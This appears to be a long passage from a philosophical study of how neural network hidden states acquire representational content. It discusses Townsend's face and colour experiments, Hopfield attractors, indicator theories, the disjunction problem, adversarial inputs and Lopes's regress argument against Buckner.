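A cluster of hidden vectors for correctly classified cats must lie inside the cat polytope, but the polytope is usually much larger. Townsend gave a trained colour network up to 100,000 random inputs, and their hidden vectors spread across the whole activation space. On Azhar's account, all of these vectors represent some colour, although many of the inputs may not correspond to any real surface. On Shea's account, a vector far from every cluster need not represent anything.

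Townsend, following a suggestion from Opie, raises a difficulty for both accounts. A network processes vectors one at a time, not regions or clusters. If content is supposed to help cause behaviour, a region seems to be the wrong kind of thing to have it. Townsend suggests that each vector in the region could instead be a vehicle, all with the same content, which would keep most of what Shea and Azhar want.

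### Assigning content by mutual information

A polytope may contain vectors from the wrong class, so Azhar needs a rule for choosing its content. The rule uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Let p(x) be the proportion of inputs in class x, p(y) the proportion whose vectors fall in region y, and p(x, y) the proportion for which both are true. The mutual information between classes and regions is the sum, over every pair of a class and a region, of

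p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

If classes and regions were independent, p(x, y) would equal p(x)p(y) for every pair, so every logarithm, and therefore the sum, would be zero. Pairs that never occur add nothing to the sum.

Suppose a network sorts five photographs of cats and five of dogs, and one dog photograph falls in the cat region. The cat region then contains six photographs and the dog region contains four.

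| Class and region | Photographs | p(x, y) | p(x)p(y) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats in the cat region | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Dogs in the cat region | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.16 |
| Cats in the dog region | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dogs in the dog region | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The total is 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit if the regions had separated the classes perfectly. Azhar gives each region the content of the class that contributes most to the total there. In the cat region, cats contribute 0.37 bits and dogs −0.16, so the region means that a cat has occurred, and the misplaced dog's vector misrepresents the dog as a cat.

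This can give a different answer from choosing the most common class in the region. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs show dogs and 10 show cats, and the cat region contains all the cats and 15 of the dogs. Cats contribute 0.20 bits and dogs −0.09, so the region still means *cat*, although most of the photographs in it show dogs. This result seems right for a cautious detector of something rare, which will often give false alarms.

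Azhar also offers the framework as a new solution to the disjunction problem. The rule chooses from a list of input classes, so no region can mean *cat or fox* if that class isn't on the list. But mutual information doesn't justify leaving it off. If the misplaced animal in the table had been a fox, cats would still contribute 0.37 bits to the cat region, while a combined class of cats and foxes would contribute 0.44. The disjunction scores higher, so only the choice of classes can exclude it, much as Shea's account needs a prior restriction to natural properties.

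### Townsend's face networks

To compare these accounts with O'Brien and Opie's resemblance theory, Townsend trained many small networks, first on two sets of face photographs. One set had 8 photographs of each of 10 people, varying in expression, and the other had 11 of each of 15 people, varying in expression, lighting and glasses. For each set, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller ones, five of each size from 5 to 25 hidden units, for a total of 250 networks across both sets. Every network had one output unit per person, and accuracy on held-out photographs was between 91% and 99%.

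The distances between people's centroids largely agree across the 80-unit networks, but hardly at all across the smaller ones. Townsend found a similar contrast in how the networks arranged the photographs of a single person. The average correlations for the two sets were 0.66 and 0.87 for the larger networks, and less than 0.1 and 0.23 for the smaller ones.

The smaller networks are evidence against the idea that distances between centroids determine content, and they are also the best evidence in the thesis that clusters or polytopes carry it. Townsend acknowledges that the only structure these networks appear to share is the separation of one person's photographs from another's.

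The 80-unit networks fit the resemblance theory better, but imperfectly. In one of them, Townsend could not tell whether people would find the two faces closest together in activation space more alike than the two farthest apart.

### Townsend's colour networks

The colour experiments used the Munsell system, which describes a colour by its hue, its value (how light it is) and its chroma (how saturated it is). Townsend trained separate networks to classify each of these. On the 627 samples from Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, he trained 120 networks for hue, 120 for value and 105 for chroma. A larger set had 1,269 samples, each measured at 421 wavelengths, and covered ten hues instead of five. Townsend trained 105 networks on it for each task, bringing the total to 660. The networks had up to 25 hidden units and classified at least 98% of samples correctly for hue and value, and about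 90% for chroma.

Townsend then used Laakso and Cottrell's measure to compare lists of distances. In each cell below, the first correlation is for the smaller set of samples and the second is for the larger.

| Comparison | Hue | Value | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with the same task, all vectors | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.81, 0.78 |
| Networks with the same task, centroids | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |
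| Networks with the same task, vectors within a category | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| Hidden centroids and the Munsell arrangement | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Hidden centroids and input centroids | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.80 |

The structure also depended on the task. When two networks received the same samples but classified different aspects of colour, the correlations between their hidden layers ranged from 0.07 to 0.57. Networks trained on five hues and networks trained on ten represented the five shared hues similarly, with a correlation of 0.90 between the centroids.

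The match with human judgement is less impressive than the correlations make it seem. Townsend used the Munsell system as a stand-in for people's colour judgements, placing the hues at equal intervals around a circle and the levels of value and chroma along lines. Five equally spaced points on a circle have only two distances between them, one for neighbours and one for the rest, so the five-hue comparison mostly tests whether neighbouring hues are closer together. The ten-hue comparison is more demanding, and its correlation is 0.97. But the last row of the table shows that the hidden centroids also resemble the average measurements of the light. Some of the order Townsend found may have been in the inputs before training, and comparing the input centroids with the Munsell arrangement would help show how much.

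Townsend concludes that the colour results support O'Brien and Opie and contradict Shea. They do support O'Brien and Opie's resemblance theory, which predicts a match between the hidden layer and the domain; a mismatch would have counted against it. But I don't think they contradict Shea, who denies that relations among clusters determine content. Those relations could fail to determine content even if every network arranged its clusters in exactly the same way. Azhar can also accept the results, and even suggests comparing networks by the distances between the centres of their polytopes.

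Townsend wrote the thesis at the University of Adelaide, in a department associated with the resemblance theory. The experiments concentrate on distances, which are central to that theory and secondary for its rivals. The department's association with the theory is no reason to distrust the correlations.

The correlations within categories are harder for Shea and Azhar to accommodate. If every red sample put the network into a state with the same content, there would be no reason to expect different networks to arrange the reds similarly, but to a moderate degree they do. Shea could describe these differences at a finer level if later processing depends on them, but a hue classifier only has to output "red". Townsend accepts that these networks make no explicit use of the finer arrangement and calls it unexploited content, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. Someone who thinks content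 must affect what a network does would deny that the arrangement is content.

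## Content from stable activation

If a hidden state gets its content from whatever reliably produces it, two networks could arrange their states for red samples quite differently and still share the content *red*. Red samples would only need to keep producing the relevant state in each network, in good light and bad. A state is stable in a recurrent network when activity settles into it, and in a feedforward network when the same kind of input keeps producing it.

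### Settling

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a recurrent network that recovers a whole memory from any large enough part of it. Each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1) and connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions. To store one pattern p, we set the weight between units i and j to the product of their values in the pattern, wᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ. The weight is positive if the two units have the same value in the pattern and negative if they differ.

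The network updates one unit at a time. Unit i adds up the values sⱼ of the other units, each multiplied by its weight, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each state of the network also has an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i and j that differ

When a unit changes to match the sign of its total, the energy falls by twice the size of that total. Since the energy never rises and the network has a finite number of states, the changes must eventually stop.

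Suppose six units store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1), and we start the network with units 2 and 3 wrong.

| Update | Total reaching the unit | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | −5 |
| Unit 3 | −5 | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) | −15 |

The network has recovered the pattern, and further updates do not change it. A state to which the network returns after a small disturbance, like this one, is called an attractor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) compared recovering a pattern to trying to remember the word for the sloping floor of a cinema, and thinking of "ramp" and "radial" before arriving at "rake".

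Reversing every sign in the stored pattern gives another attractor, also with energy −15. Nobody stored this one, but a starting state with four or more wrong units will settle there. A network that stores several patterns can also have attractors that blend three of them. So an activation pattern can be stable without representing anything the network learned.

### Measuring recurrence

For a feedforward network, we need to measure how much the activation vector changes when the same thing appears in different views. Suppose we photograph one cat from the front, from the side and in dim light, and the small network with two hidden units produces (0.94, 0.18), (0.90, 0.26) and (0.86, 0.16). The average of these vectors is (0.90, 0.20), and their average squared distance from it is 0.0029.

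Whether that is a small amount depends on how far apart different things are. Let a dog and a truck have average vectors at the dog and truck centroids, (0.7, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3), with the same scatter across views. The averages for the three items lie at a mean squared distance of 0.122 from their common centre. Dividing the variation within items by the variation between them gives

0.0029 / 0.122 = 0.024

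A ratio near 0 means that the layer responds to each item almost identically across views. A ratio above 1 means that responses vary more between views of one item than between items. Dividing by the variation between items also keeps a broken layer that gives (0, 0) for everything from counting as stable, because its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

If we now compare the cat with a second cat whose average vector is (0.88, 0.22) and whose views scatter by the same amount, the variation between items drops to 0.0002 and the ratio rises to about 15, even though the first cat's photographs still produce the same vectors. The layer responds stably to cats, but its response doesn't distinguish these two cats.

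This complicates the stability proposal, which holds that what the cat pattern represents doesn't depend on the positions of the dog and truck patterns. That may still be true, but under this measure, whether the cat pattern is stable does depend on those positions. A defender could instead use the next layer to set the scale, counting a difference between two vectors as small if the next layer responds to both in the same way.

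### Stable patterns as conscious experience

O'Brien and Opie, who based content on resemblance, also gave stability an important role. In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (1999), they argue that stable activation patterns are the brain's explicit representations, and that a conscious experience is identical to such a pattern.

Information is explicit, in their sense, if each item has its own physical object. It is only potentially explicit if the system can produce such an object when prompted. In the six-unit network, the stored pattern is always potentially explicit in the weights, and it becomes explicit when the activity settles. If the network stored several patterns, every weight would contribute to all of them, so no pattern would have weights of its own.

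O'Brien and Opie give two reasons for requiring stability. Before a network settles, its activity changes so fast that there is no determinate pattern to interpret. And a second network that takes its input from the first can't settle until that input is stable.

O'Brien and Opie call their theory a vehicle theory of consciousness because it explains experience by what the brain's representations are. Most theories in cognitive science are process theories, which explain experience by what the brain does with its representations. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. On O'Brien and Opie's theory, a stable pattern of activation is an experience even if it affects nothing else.

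They argue that the brain in dreamless sleep is active but has no experience, because neurons without input fire at random rates and form no stable pattern. They also cite a patient, described by the neuroscientist Semir Zeki, who could no longer see motion after damage to part of her cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, but the rest of her vision seemed normal, and she could still perceive movement by hearing and touch. This fits the idea that each network produces its own element of experience. However, the case shows that the damaged area was necessary for seeing motion, and a process theorist could accept that too.

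The theory doesn't apply to a classifier running on an ordinary computer. O'Brien and Opie hold that the computer stores numbers that describe an activation pattern, and that a simulated pattern is no more a real one than a simulated hurricane is a real hurricane. In a commentary published with the article, Cleeremans and Jiménez reply that this is merely a matter of belief unless there is an argument about what the simulation lacks.

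### Objections to the role of stability

Gilman, another commentator, points out that the article uses "stable" both for a trained network's consistent response to an input and for neurons firing together at a constant rate. Both senses are too broad. A network firing at its usual background rate is fairly constant, and reflex circuits and the retina respond more consistently than most of the brain, but few people think any of them is conscious.

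Dennett and Westbury (1999) argue in *Stability is not intrinsic* that whether a network is stable can depend on what reads it. If two units alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a second network that reads them at every step receives a changing signal, while one that reads them at every other step receives a constant one. A reader may also treat many different states as the same, as the small network's output layer does when it labels both (0.9, 0.2) and the fox's (0.85, 0.25) as "cat". If stability depends on the reader, it can't be the purely internal property that a vehicle theory needs.

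Other commentators doubt that only settled activity matters. Cleeremans and Jiménez note that in many models a network starts to process its input before that input has settled, so unsettled patterns also have effects. They see no reason to deny that these patterns represent. Lloyd asks about a brain state that changes slowly and steadily, which seems unlikely to be unconscious. Mangan, in *What's new here?*, objects instead that unconscious networks should settle too. A network usually carries the most information when it has settled, and O'Brien and Opie have to suppose that all the brain's unconscious networks lack this advantage.

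O'Brien and Opie reply to the point about unsettled activity that a network can't complete its processing without sufficiently stable input. The network could still start processing before its input is stable, so their reply doesn't conflict with the models that Cleeremans and Jiménez describe. But it makes stability a matter of degree, and it is hard to see why a difference of degree should mark the boundary between representing and not representing.

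Even if O'Brien and Opie are right about consciousness, their theory does not derive content from stability. Stability makes a pattern a vehicle, and its content depends on how positions in activation space map onto things in the world. Lloyd illustrates the gap with a thought experiment in which scientists assemble a brain in a vat and switch it off less than a second later. While it is on, it has the same activity as an ordinary person's brain, including apparent memories of high school, and Lloyd thinks it has the same experience. But nothing has ever connected its states to a school, so on most theories they do not represent one.

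### Indicators

Indicator theories use causes to supply the missing connection. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) points out that causal dependence alone would seem to make a broken window represent the rock that broke it. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Fred Dretske added a requirement about function, under which a state represents a condition if evolution or learning gave the state its role in the system because it depends on that condition.

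Morgan illustrates this with cells in the frog's retina. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found that these cells respond most strongly to small, dark, moving dots, but described them as bug detectors. On Dretske's account, the cells do represent bugs if they came to control the frog's tongue because their response to bugs helped frogs catch them.

William Ramsey, whose 2007 book Morgan criticizes, thinks such states are triggers and don't represent anything. An infrared sensor turns on an automatic tap when someone's hands approach, and we can explain how the tap works without saying the sensor represents hands. Similarly, someone who plants a tree for its afternoon shade uses the way its shadow depends on the sun, but doesn't use the shadow to learn where the sun is. Ramsey takes the same view of the stable patterns in trained neural networks.

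Morgan replies that the tree example shows only that something can be a useful indicator without being a representation. Neurons that respond to temperature help a fruit fly stay cool, and they may also carry information for it about where the heat is. Dretske's theory also requires that the state guide behaviour towards the thing it indicates, which the tree's shadow doesn't do when someone merely sits in it.

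Morgan claims more broadly that indicators and structural representations are the same thing. A tree's shadow indicates the height of the sun because differences in the shadow's length correspond to differences in the sun's height. Even a car's oil light preserves a very simple structure, since its two states correspond to two conditions of the oil. Conversely, a structure needs a causal connection to the world to represent one thing and not everything else that shares its form. Somalian cavefish, which evolved in darkness for millions of years, have a 47-hour internal clock that does not respond to daylight. On Morgan's analysis, the clock does not represent the day, either as an indicator or as a structure.

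The argument shows that an indicator always has some structure, but not that its content depends on that structure. Suppose a classifier represented cats, dogs and trucks as three points equally far from each other. Each state could indicate its class perfectly, even though the distances would not reflect that cats are more like dogs than like trucks. An indicator theorist could still say what each state is about, but a theorist who derives content from graded similarities could not, because the states are all equally similar.

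### The disjunction problem

Reliability alone does not determine what an indicator indicates. Suppose we show the small network 900 cats, 100 small foxes and 1,000 dogs. It goes into its cat state for 855 of the cats, 60 of the foxes and none of the dogs. Of the 900 cats, 800 are in good light, and 792 of those produce the state. We can measure reliability as how often the condition holds when the state occurs, or as how often the state occurs when the condition holds.

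| Candidate content | Condition holds, given the state | State occurs, given the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in good light | 87% | 99% |
| Cat | 93% | 95% |
| Cat or small fox | 100% | 91.5% |

If a state's content is the condition that the state guarantees, the content is *cat or small fox* rather than *cat*, which is the disjunction problem again. If the content is the condition that most reliably produces the state, it is narrower than *cat*, such as *cat in good light* or possibly even *cat in good light facing the camera*.

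One repair is to count only what causes the state in good conditions. That rules out a horse that produces a dog state in the dark, but a small fox may look like a cat even in perfect light. Another repair is to count only the causes that were present while the network was learning. But a fox would have produced the cat state then too, if the network had been shown one, so the reliable connection already included foxes.

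Jerry Fodor's own solution was that foxes produce the cat state only because cats do, whereas cats would still produce it if foxes did not. This asymmetry is hard to find in a classifier, because further training could stop the network responding to foxes while keeping its response to cats, or the reverse.

### What training supplies as a function

Dretske's requirement offers another solution. If the cat state has the function of responding to cats, then its activation by a fox is an error, however often it happens. Natural selection supplies the function in a frog, and training is the obvious source in a classifier.

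If the training set contained no foxes, foxes don't help explain why training produced the cat state. That excludes *cat or small fox*. But if every cat in the training set had pointed ears and no dog did, pointed ears do help explain it. The state's function might then be to respond to furry things with pointed ears, which include the fox.

Adding foxes labelled "other" to the training set would help the network separate them from cats. Suppose it gives a fox a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "other". The loss on that photograph is 2.3 and would be 0.1 if the probabilities were swapped, so training pushes the fox's vector away from the cats' vectors. How precisely training determines a function therefore depends on which alternatives the training set contains. A designer can keep adding alternatives, but no finite set of photographs will include everything that might be mistaken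 for a cat.

The frog's cells raise a similar question, since small dark moving dots and bugs usually occur together. But only bugs feed the frog, which is a reason to say that the cells' function concerns bugs. Training a classifier involves no equivalent of being fed. The classifier's loss depends on the label, so if someone mislabels a fox as a cat, training rewards the network for outputting "cat". Strictly speaking, training gives the state the function of helping to predict the label "cat". To say that the function concerns cats themselves, we have to bring in the people who wrote the labels and what they meant by them.

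A hidden unit's function can also differ from what its responses suggest. Morgan cites a network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded much like the edge and line detectors in the visual cortex, but their role in the network was to extract information about curvature. So to identify the function a unit acquired in training, we need to know how later layers use its output as well as which inputs activate it most strongly.

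### Content that depends on an interpreter

Verhaegh's *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks* (*Communication & Cognition*, 2009) makes the role of people explicit. It uses Kant's theory of judgement to distinguish two forms of intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something.

The first, objective-determinant intentionality, belongs to judgements that place a particular thing under a general concept and claim to be valid for everyone, such as "This rose is red". Verhaegh assigns it to a network's outputs. In the paper's example, a network that has learned the logical operation "or" outputs 1 for the input (0, 1). If a user takes 1 to mean true and 0 to mean false, the output implements the judgement that an "or" statement is true when only its second part is. Verhaegh allows that without an interpreter, the output may not be about anything. Likewise, a user can take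 a classifier's output to place the animal in a photograph under the concept of a cat.

Verhaegh assigns pre-determinant intentionality to the choice of weights and to the series of choices that a learning algorithm makes. A pre-determinant judgement need not be true, but it is useful because it leads to true ones. For example, someone who thinks "The devil is an Englishman" might therefore predict, correctly, that an English business partner is about to steal some documents. Similarly, a set of weights is not a claim about the world, but it leads the network towards correct outputs, and a series of weight changes that reduces the error can guide the next change.

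This account barely covers hidden activation vectors, and Verhaegh refers readers to Shea for those. Verhaegh accepts that clusters may be one vehicle of content among others. The account also probably doesn't explain why weights are about anything. Any procedure that tends to produce correct outputs could count as suggesting them, even changing the weights at random and discarding the changes that fail. Verhaegh presents the account as a useful interpretation and allows that there may be others, so it is better understood as a way of describing training than as a rival to Dretske's theory.

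### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The alteration works by adding up many tiny effects. Suppose unit 1 of the small network receives 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If we change every pixel by 0.008, about two steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, and choose each direction to lower the unit's total, the total falls by

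10,000 × 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.8

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically alter the total by only 0.008. In a deeper network, an attacker can find the right directions by using backpropagation to calculate how changing each pixel would alter the loss, with the weights held fixed.

The cat's vector was (0.9, 0.2). Unit 1 now falls to 0.1, and unit 2 hardly changes if its input weights are unrelated to those of unit 1. The new vector is about (0.1, 0.2), close to the truck centroid, though the photograph still looks like a cat. The response to this cat is therefore unstable under a barely visible change, even though it was stable when we changed the viewpoint and the lighting.

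The ratio of variation within items to variation between them can easily fail to reveal this. If one in every thousand views of each item is displaced by this much, the ratio rises only from 0.024 to 0.029. To test whether the layer is stable under small alterations, one should measure the largest change that any of them can produce rather than an average over ordinary photographs.

A feedforward network has no mechanism for restoring the original vector after a disturbance, whereas the six-unit recurrent network corrected two wrong units by settling. But a larger disturbance can move a recurrent network into a different attractor, and it will then hold the wrong pattern just as steadily.

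Perhaps the network's truck state tracks a faint pattern of pixels that usually accompanies trucks, and the altered photograph of the cat contains that pattern. The state would then be accurate, and we would be misunderstanding its content if we said that the network misrepresents the cat as a truck. This is the disjunction problem again, but it is harder here than in the fox example because the pattern may be one that people can't see and have no word for.

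If content depends on function, what the state represents depends on how the network was trained. If the faint pattern was common in the training photographs of trucks and helped the network to label them, there is as much reason to say that the state represents the pattern as that it represents wheels. The state misrepresents the cat if the pattern was absent from those photographs, because the response to it is then a side effect. In adversarial training, engineers alter photographs during training but give them their correct labels. Responding to the faint pattern then raises the loss, so training no longer gives the truck state the function of tracking it.

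## Whether a classifier can represent a particular thing

Someone who looks at a duck can judge that there is a duck nearby. They can also judge that *that* is a duck, and *Particular Thoughts & Singular Thought* holds that seeing the duck puts them in a position to make this second judgement. The first judgement would still be true if a different duck had been there, but the second is about that particular duck. A classifier's output "cat" can be read as either "there is a cat here" or "this is a cat". The contents proposed so far for hidden states have mostly been types, and there is a simple argument that nothing inside a classifier could give its states any other kind of content.

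### The duplicate argument

Suppose two cats, Minnow and Pickle, look exactly alike. We photograph each on the same rug in the same light, and the two image files contain identical pixel values.

1. After training, the weights and biases of a feedforward classifier stay fixed.
2. With fixed weights, each layer computes a function of the pixel values, so the same pixels always give the same activation vector.
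3. The two photographs therefore give the same vector, say (0.9, 0.2).
4. The later layers receive only this vector, so they also do the same thing in both cases.
5. Nothing inside the network differs between the two cases, so nothing inside it makes the state about Minnow rather than Pickle.

The argument only requires that two cats could give identical files, even though real cats never would. If Minnow had one bent whisker, the vectors might differ, but a third cat with the same bent whisker would raise the same problem. Distances between vectors don't help either, because the vectors for Minnow and Pickle are the same point and so are equally far from every other point.

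The argument leaves open whether the state is about Minnow. If it is, something outside the network must make it so.

### Causal origin

The obvious reason to say that a classifier's state represents Minnow is that Minnow was in front of the camera. We treat photographs this way. Two prints can be indistinguishable even though one is of Minnow and the other is of Pickle, because the light came from different cats. The philosopher Gareth Evans called the corresponding view of thought the photograph model of mental representation. He also asked what makes it true that someone loves one identical twin rather than the other. If the lover has met one twin and never heard of the other, that meeting seems to determine which twin they love, even if every description they could give fits both.

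According to *perceptual content* (2018), perceptions that employ the same perceptual capacities have the same type of content, but each perception's content also includes the particular thing perceived, if there is one. If we extend this view to a classifier, the states for Minnow and Pickle have the same type of content but are about different cats. A computer-generated picture of a cat could also produce (0.9, 0.2), and that state would have the same type of content without being about any particular cat.

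The light, the camera's sensor and the image file also helped to produce the vector, though, so we need a reason to pick Minnow as the thing it represents. The training task gives us one, since people chose the labels to describe animals and not sensors. A harder problem is that the cat's identity makes no difference to anything the network does. A person who sees a duck can follow that duck with their eyes or walk towards it, but the classifier can do nothing with Minnow that it wouldn't do with Pickle.

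A state's causal origin may still be enough to make error possible, as in the fox example. The cause determines which animal the state is about, and the pattern of activity determines what the state represents about it. A classifier can therefore be wrong about a particular fox even if no part of its activity stands for that fox.

### Memory and context

In a system with memory, the hidden state depends on both the current pixels x and a stored record m, so we can write it as h = f(x, m). If Minnow came in from the left and Pickle from the right, the records differ, so the hidden states can differ even when the current images match.

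Such a system can mistake one individual for another of the same type, which an ordinary classifier can't do. Suppose there are two cats, Minnow and Pickle. Minnow walks behind a sofa, Pickle walks out at the other end, and the system keeps using the same record. The system is still right that it is tracking a cat, but it has mistaken Pickle for Minnow. This counts as an error only if the record was supposed to track one particular cat, which is the role Pylyshyn gave his mental pointers.

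But the duplicate argument applies again to x and m together. Two systems in two identical houses, one with Minnow and one with Pickle, could have the same history of inputs and the same records. Memory narrows down the candidates, but we still have to mention that Minnow started a record to explain why it is a record of Minnow. Memory also gives this causal connection a use, because the system now treats some inputs as coming from the same cat again.

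Context can also link an internal state to a particular thing when the system has no perception. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses a structure inside a language model that responds to the whole expression "Golden Gate Bridge", which the model associates with San Francisco, the bay and a certain appearance. The paper argues that this structure behaves like "an internal handle for an entity", and it is more specific than a response to bridges in general. Yet a model trained on the same text in a world with a duplicate bridge would have the same structure. The structure is connected to our bridge through the people who saw the bridge and wrote about it.

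### The image as the content

One could avoid the problem by saying that the hidden state represents the input image and never a cat. The two photographs have the same pixels, so on this view there is no difference between them that the hidden state fails to represent.

This works only if "the image" means a pattern of pixel values, which is itself a type. Two files with the same values are two particulars, and the network can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish the cats. Different patterns can also produce the same activation vector. The unit with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1 gives 0.3 both for pixel values of 0.5 and 0.8 and for values of 0.4 and 0.6. Training a network to classify usually increases this loss of information about the pixel values.

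The proposal also makes it hard to describe the classifier's response to the fox as a mistake. If the state is only about pixels, it doesn't represent what animal was there, so it can't be false of the fox. In *Models in the Brain*, Ryder likewise denies that the brain's representations are typically about the stimulation closest to the senses. On Ryder's theory, they are about the individuals, kinds and properties that explain that stimulation.

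### How convolutional networks abstract

Most of the debate about whether image classifiers represent objects at all concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and calculates a weighted total at each position. One kernel might give a high value wherever there is a vertical edge. A pooling layer then summarizes neighbouring positions, often by keeping only the largest value, which is called max-pooling. If the kernel gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 at four neighbouring positions, max-pooling gives 0.9, and the result is the same if the edge moves one position and the values become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2.

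Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that these operations solve an old problem about general ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalenon; but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, because no mental picture of a triangle could have all those properties. For Buckner, the general idea is a region of a similarity space rather than a picture. A series of transformations has rearranged this space so that triangles of different shapes and sizes end up near one another.

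Buckner calls the process transformational abstraction. Position, size and rotation are "nuisance" variables because they change the pixels without changing what kind of thing is there. At first, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. Each round of convolution and pooling reduces the effect of the nuisance variation, until the two views of the cat are closer to each other than either is to the dog.

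This is an account of types, but Buckner also makes a point about particulars. Citing work from 2016, Buckner says that the deepest layers of such networks contain the most accessible information about an object's nuisance properties, such as its pose. Other networks can use a point in the "chair" region to generate a picture of a chair at a particular angle. A point can therefore specify a chair in some detail, but this is different from referring to one, since the picture looks like a definite chair that doesn't exist.

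### Lopes's regress

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of the networks but draws the opposite conclusion. Lopes argues that if the networks form general representations by pooling similarities and leaving out differences, then an objection Edmund Husserl made to theories of that kind in *Logical Investigations* also applies to them.

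A red triangle is similar to a red square in colour and to a green triangle in shape. If a theory relies on similarity alone, its only explanation of what makes the first similarity one of colour is that it resembles other similarities the network met in training. But those similarities also resemble one another in several respects, so the same question arises at every later level, which creates a regress.

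The circularity argument is that similarity presupposes identity. Things are alike only in some respect, and stating that respect means naming something they have in common, such as the colour red. A theory that builds concepts out of similarity therefore assumes what it is meant to explain. Lopes notes that Fodor and Lepore reached much the same conclusion about similarity of content.

Lopes then extends the conclusion from concepts to objects, using an idea from W. V. Quine. A young child might respond to the presence of dog much as we respond to the presence of water, without distinguishing one dog from two, or the same dog again from another dog. To make these distinctions, in Quine's view, the child needs the "apparatus of identity and quantification", which includes plurals, pronouns, "same", "another", "all" and "some". Without it, the child's responses correspond only to "half-entities".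 Lopes thinks the same is true of convolutional networks, however accurate they are, and proposes adding a second system, a language of thought with discrete symbols, which the learned similarities would trigger once they came close enough to a kind.

### Where the regress stops

A network can respond to a similarity between two things without first identifying the respect in which they are similar, so the regress is not serious. A unit with large weights for long wavelengths and small weights for the rest will respond alike to the red triangle and the red square, because its weights make color the relevant respect. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Lopes uses as an example, has eight layers with learned weights. If we trace its similarities back through those layers, the regress ends at arithmetic on pixel values.

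Lopes could reply that pixel values do not represent anything, so ending the series with them leaves the content unexplained. That is right, but it is an objection to the theory that similarity alone determines content. We can specify what the early units respond to without mentioning similarity if our theory appeals instead to what reliably causes a state or to what training selected it for.

A classifier also groups vectors by output label, which differs from grouping them by similarity. Similarity is a matter of degree, so if one vector is 0.2 from a second and the second is 0.2 from a third, the first and third may be 0.4 apart. But if the first vector has the same label as the second, and the second has the same label as the third, then the first and third must also have the same label. Lopes quotes AlexNet's designers, who compared images by the distance between their vectors in the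 last hidden layer. They used this comparison to examine the network, but the network's output layer sorts those vectors into classes with definite boundaries.

So a classifier can treat many inputs as exactly the same in type. Lopes's argument conflates this kind of identity with the identity of objects, but its point about objects still holds, as max-pooling shows. If we round the kernel's values to 0 and 1, taking the largest of the four tests whether there is an edge at *some* position, which is a simple form of quantification. But the result is 1 whether there is one edge or two, and it doesn't identify the edge. Likewise, if a classifier outputs "cat" for two photographs, that doesn't settle whether they show the same cat.

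The missing ability doesn't necessarily require a language of thought. The tracking system in the sofa example had a limited ability to treat something as the same cat again, and it needed only a persistent record. Buckner says he isn't trying to explain concepts in the demanding sense, which requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. He also allows that networks might need extra resources for quantification to discover mathematical properties. The disagreement about the 2018 account is therefore narrower than it looks. However, *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) describes Buckner's later book as claiming that suitable networks can explain a wide range of human and animal cognitive faculties, and that broader claim makes it harder to leave the ability to keep track of individuals unexplained.

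### Individuals as sources of correlation

The theory in Ryder's *On thinking of kinds* (2006) of how brain cells come to represent kinds gives a more promising account of individuals. It starts from the observation that a kind's properties occur together for a reason. For example, birds have both beaks and feathers because they share an evolutionary history. Ryder calls whatever explains such a pattern a source of correlation.

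The theory, called SINBAD, concerns pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cerebral cortex. Each has several main branches, or dendrites, that receive signals from other cells. According to the theory, every dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's output as the others do. For example, a cell might have two dendrites, one connected to a detector for green balls and the other to a detector for whistles. If a ball and a whistle happen to occur together, each dendrite might contribute 40 units, and nothing changes. If a ball later appears alone, one dendrite contributes 40 and the other nothing, so the connection to the ball detector weakens. The dendrites can match consistently only if their inputs are related. If one also receives signals about beaks and the other about feathers, those connections grow stronger, and the cell comes to respond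 to birds.

On Ryder's account, the cell represents whatever source of correlation explains its success in matching. Suppose a cell is becoming tuned to cats and a dog sets it off. Three of its dendrites match and two do not, and the resulting adjustment makes the cell worse at matching until more cats correct it. The dog affected the cell but doesn't explain its success, so the cell represents cats and misrepresented the dog as a cat. Ryder compares the cortex to a machine that makes scale models of whatever is put into it. If a falling rock causes a lump in the finished model aeroplane, that does not make it a model of the rock.

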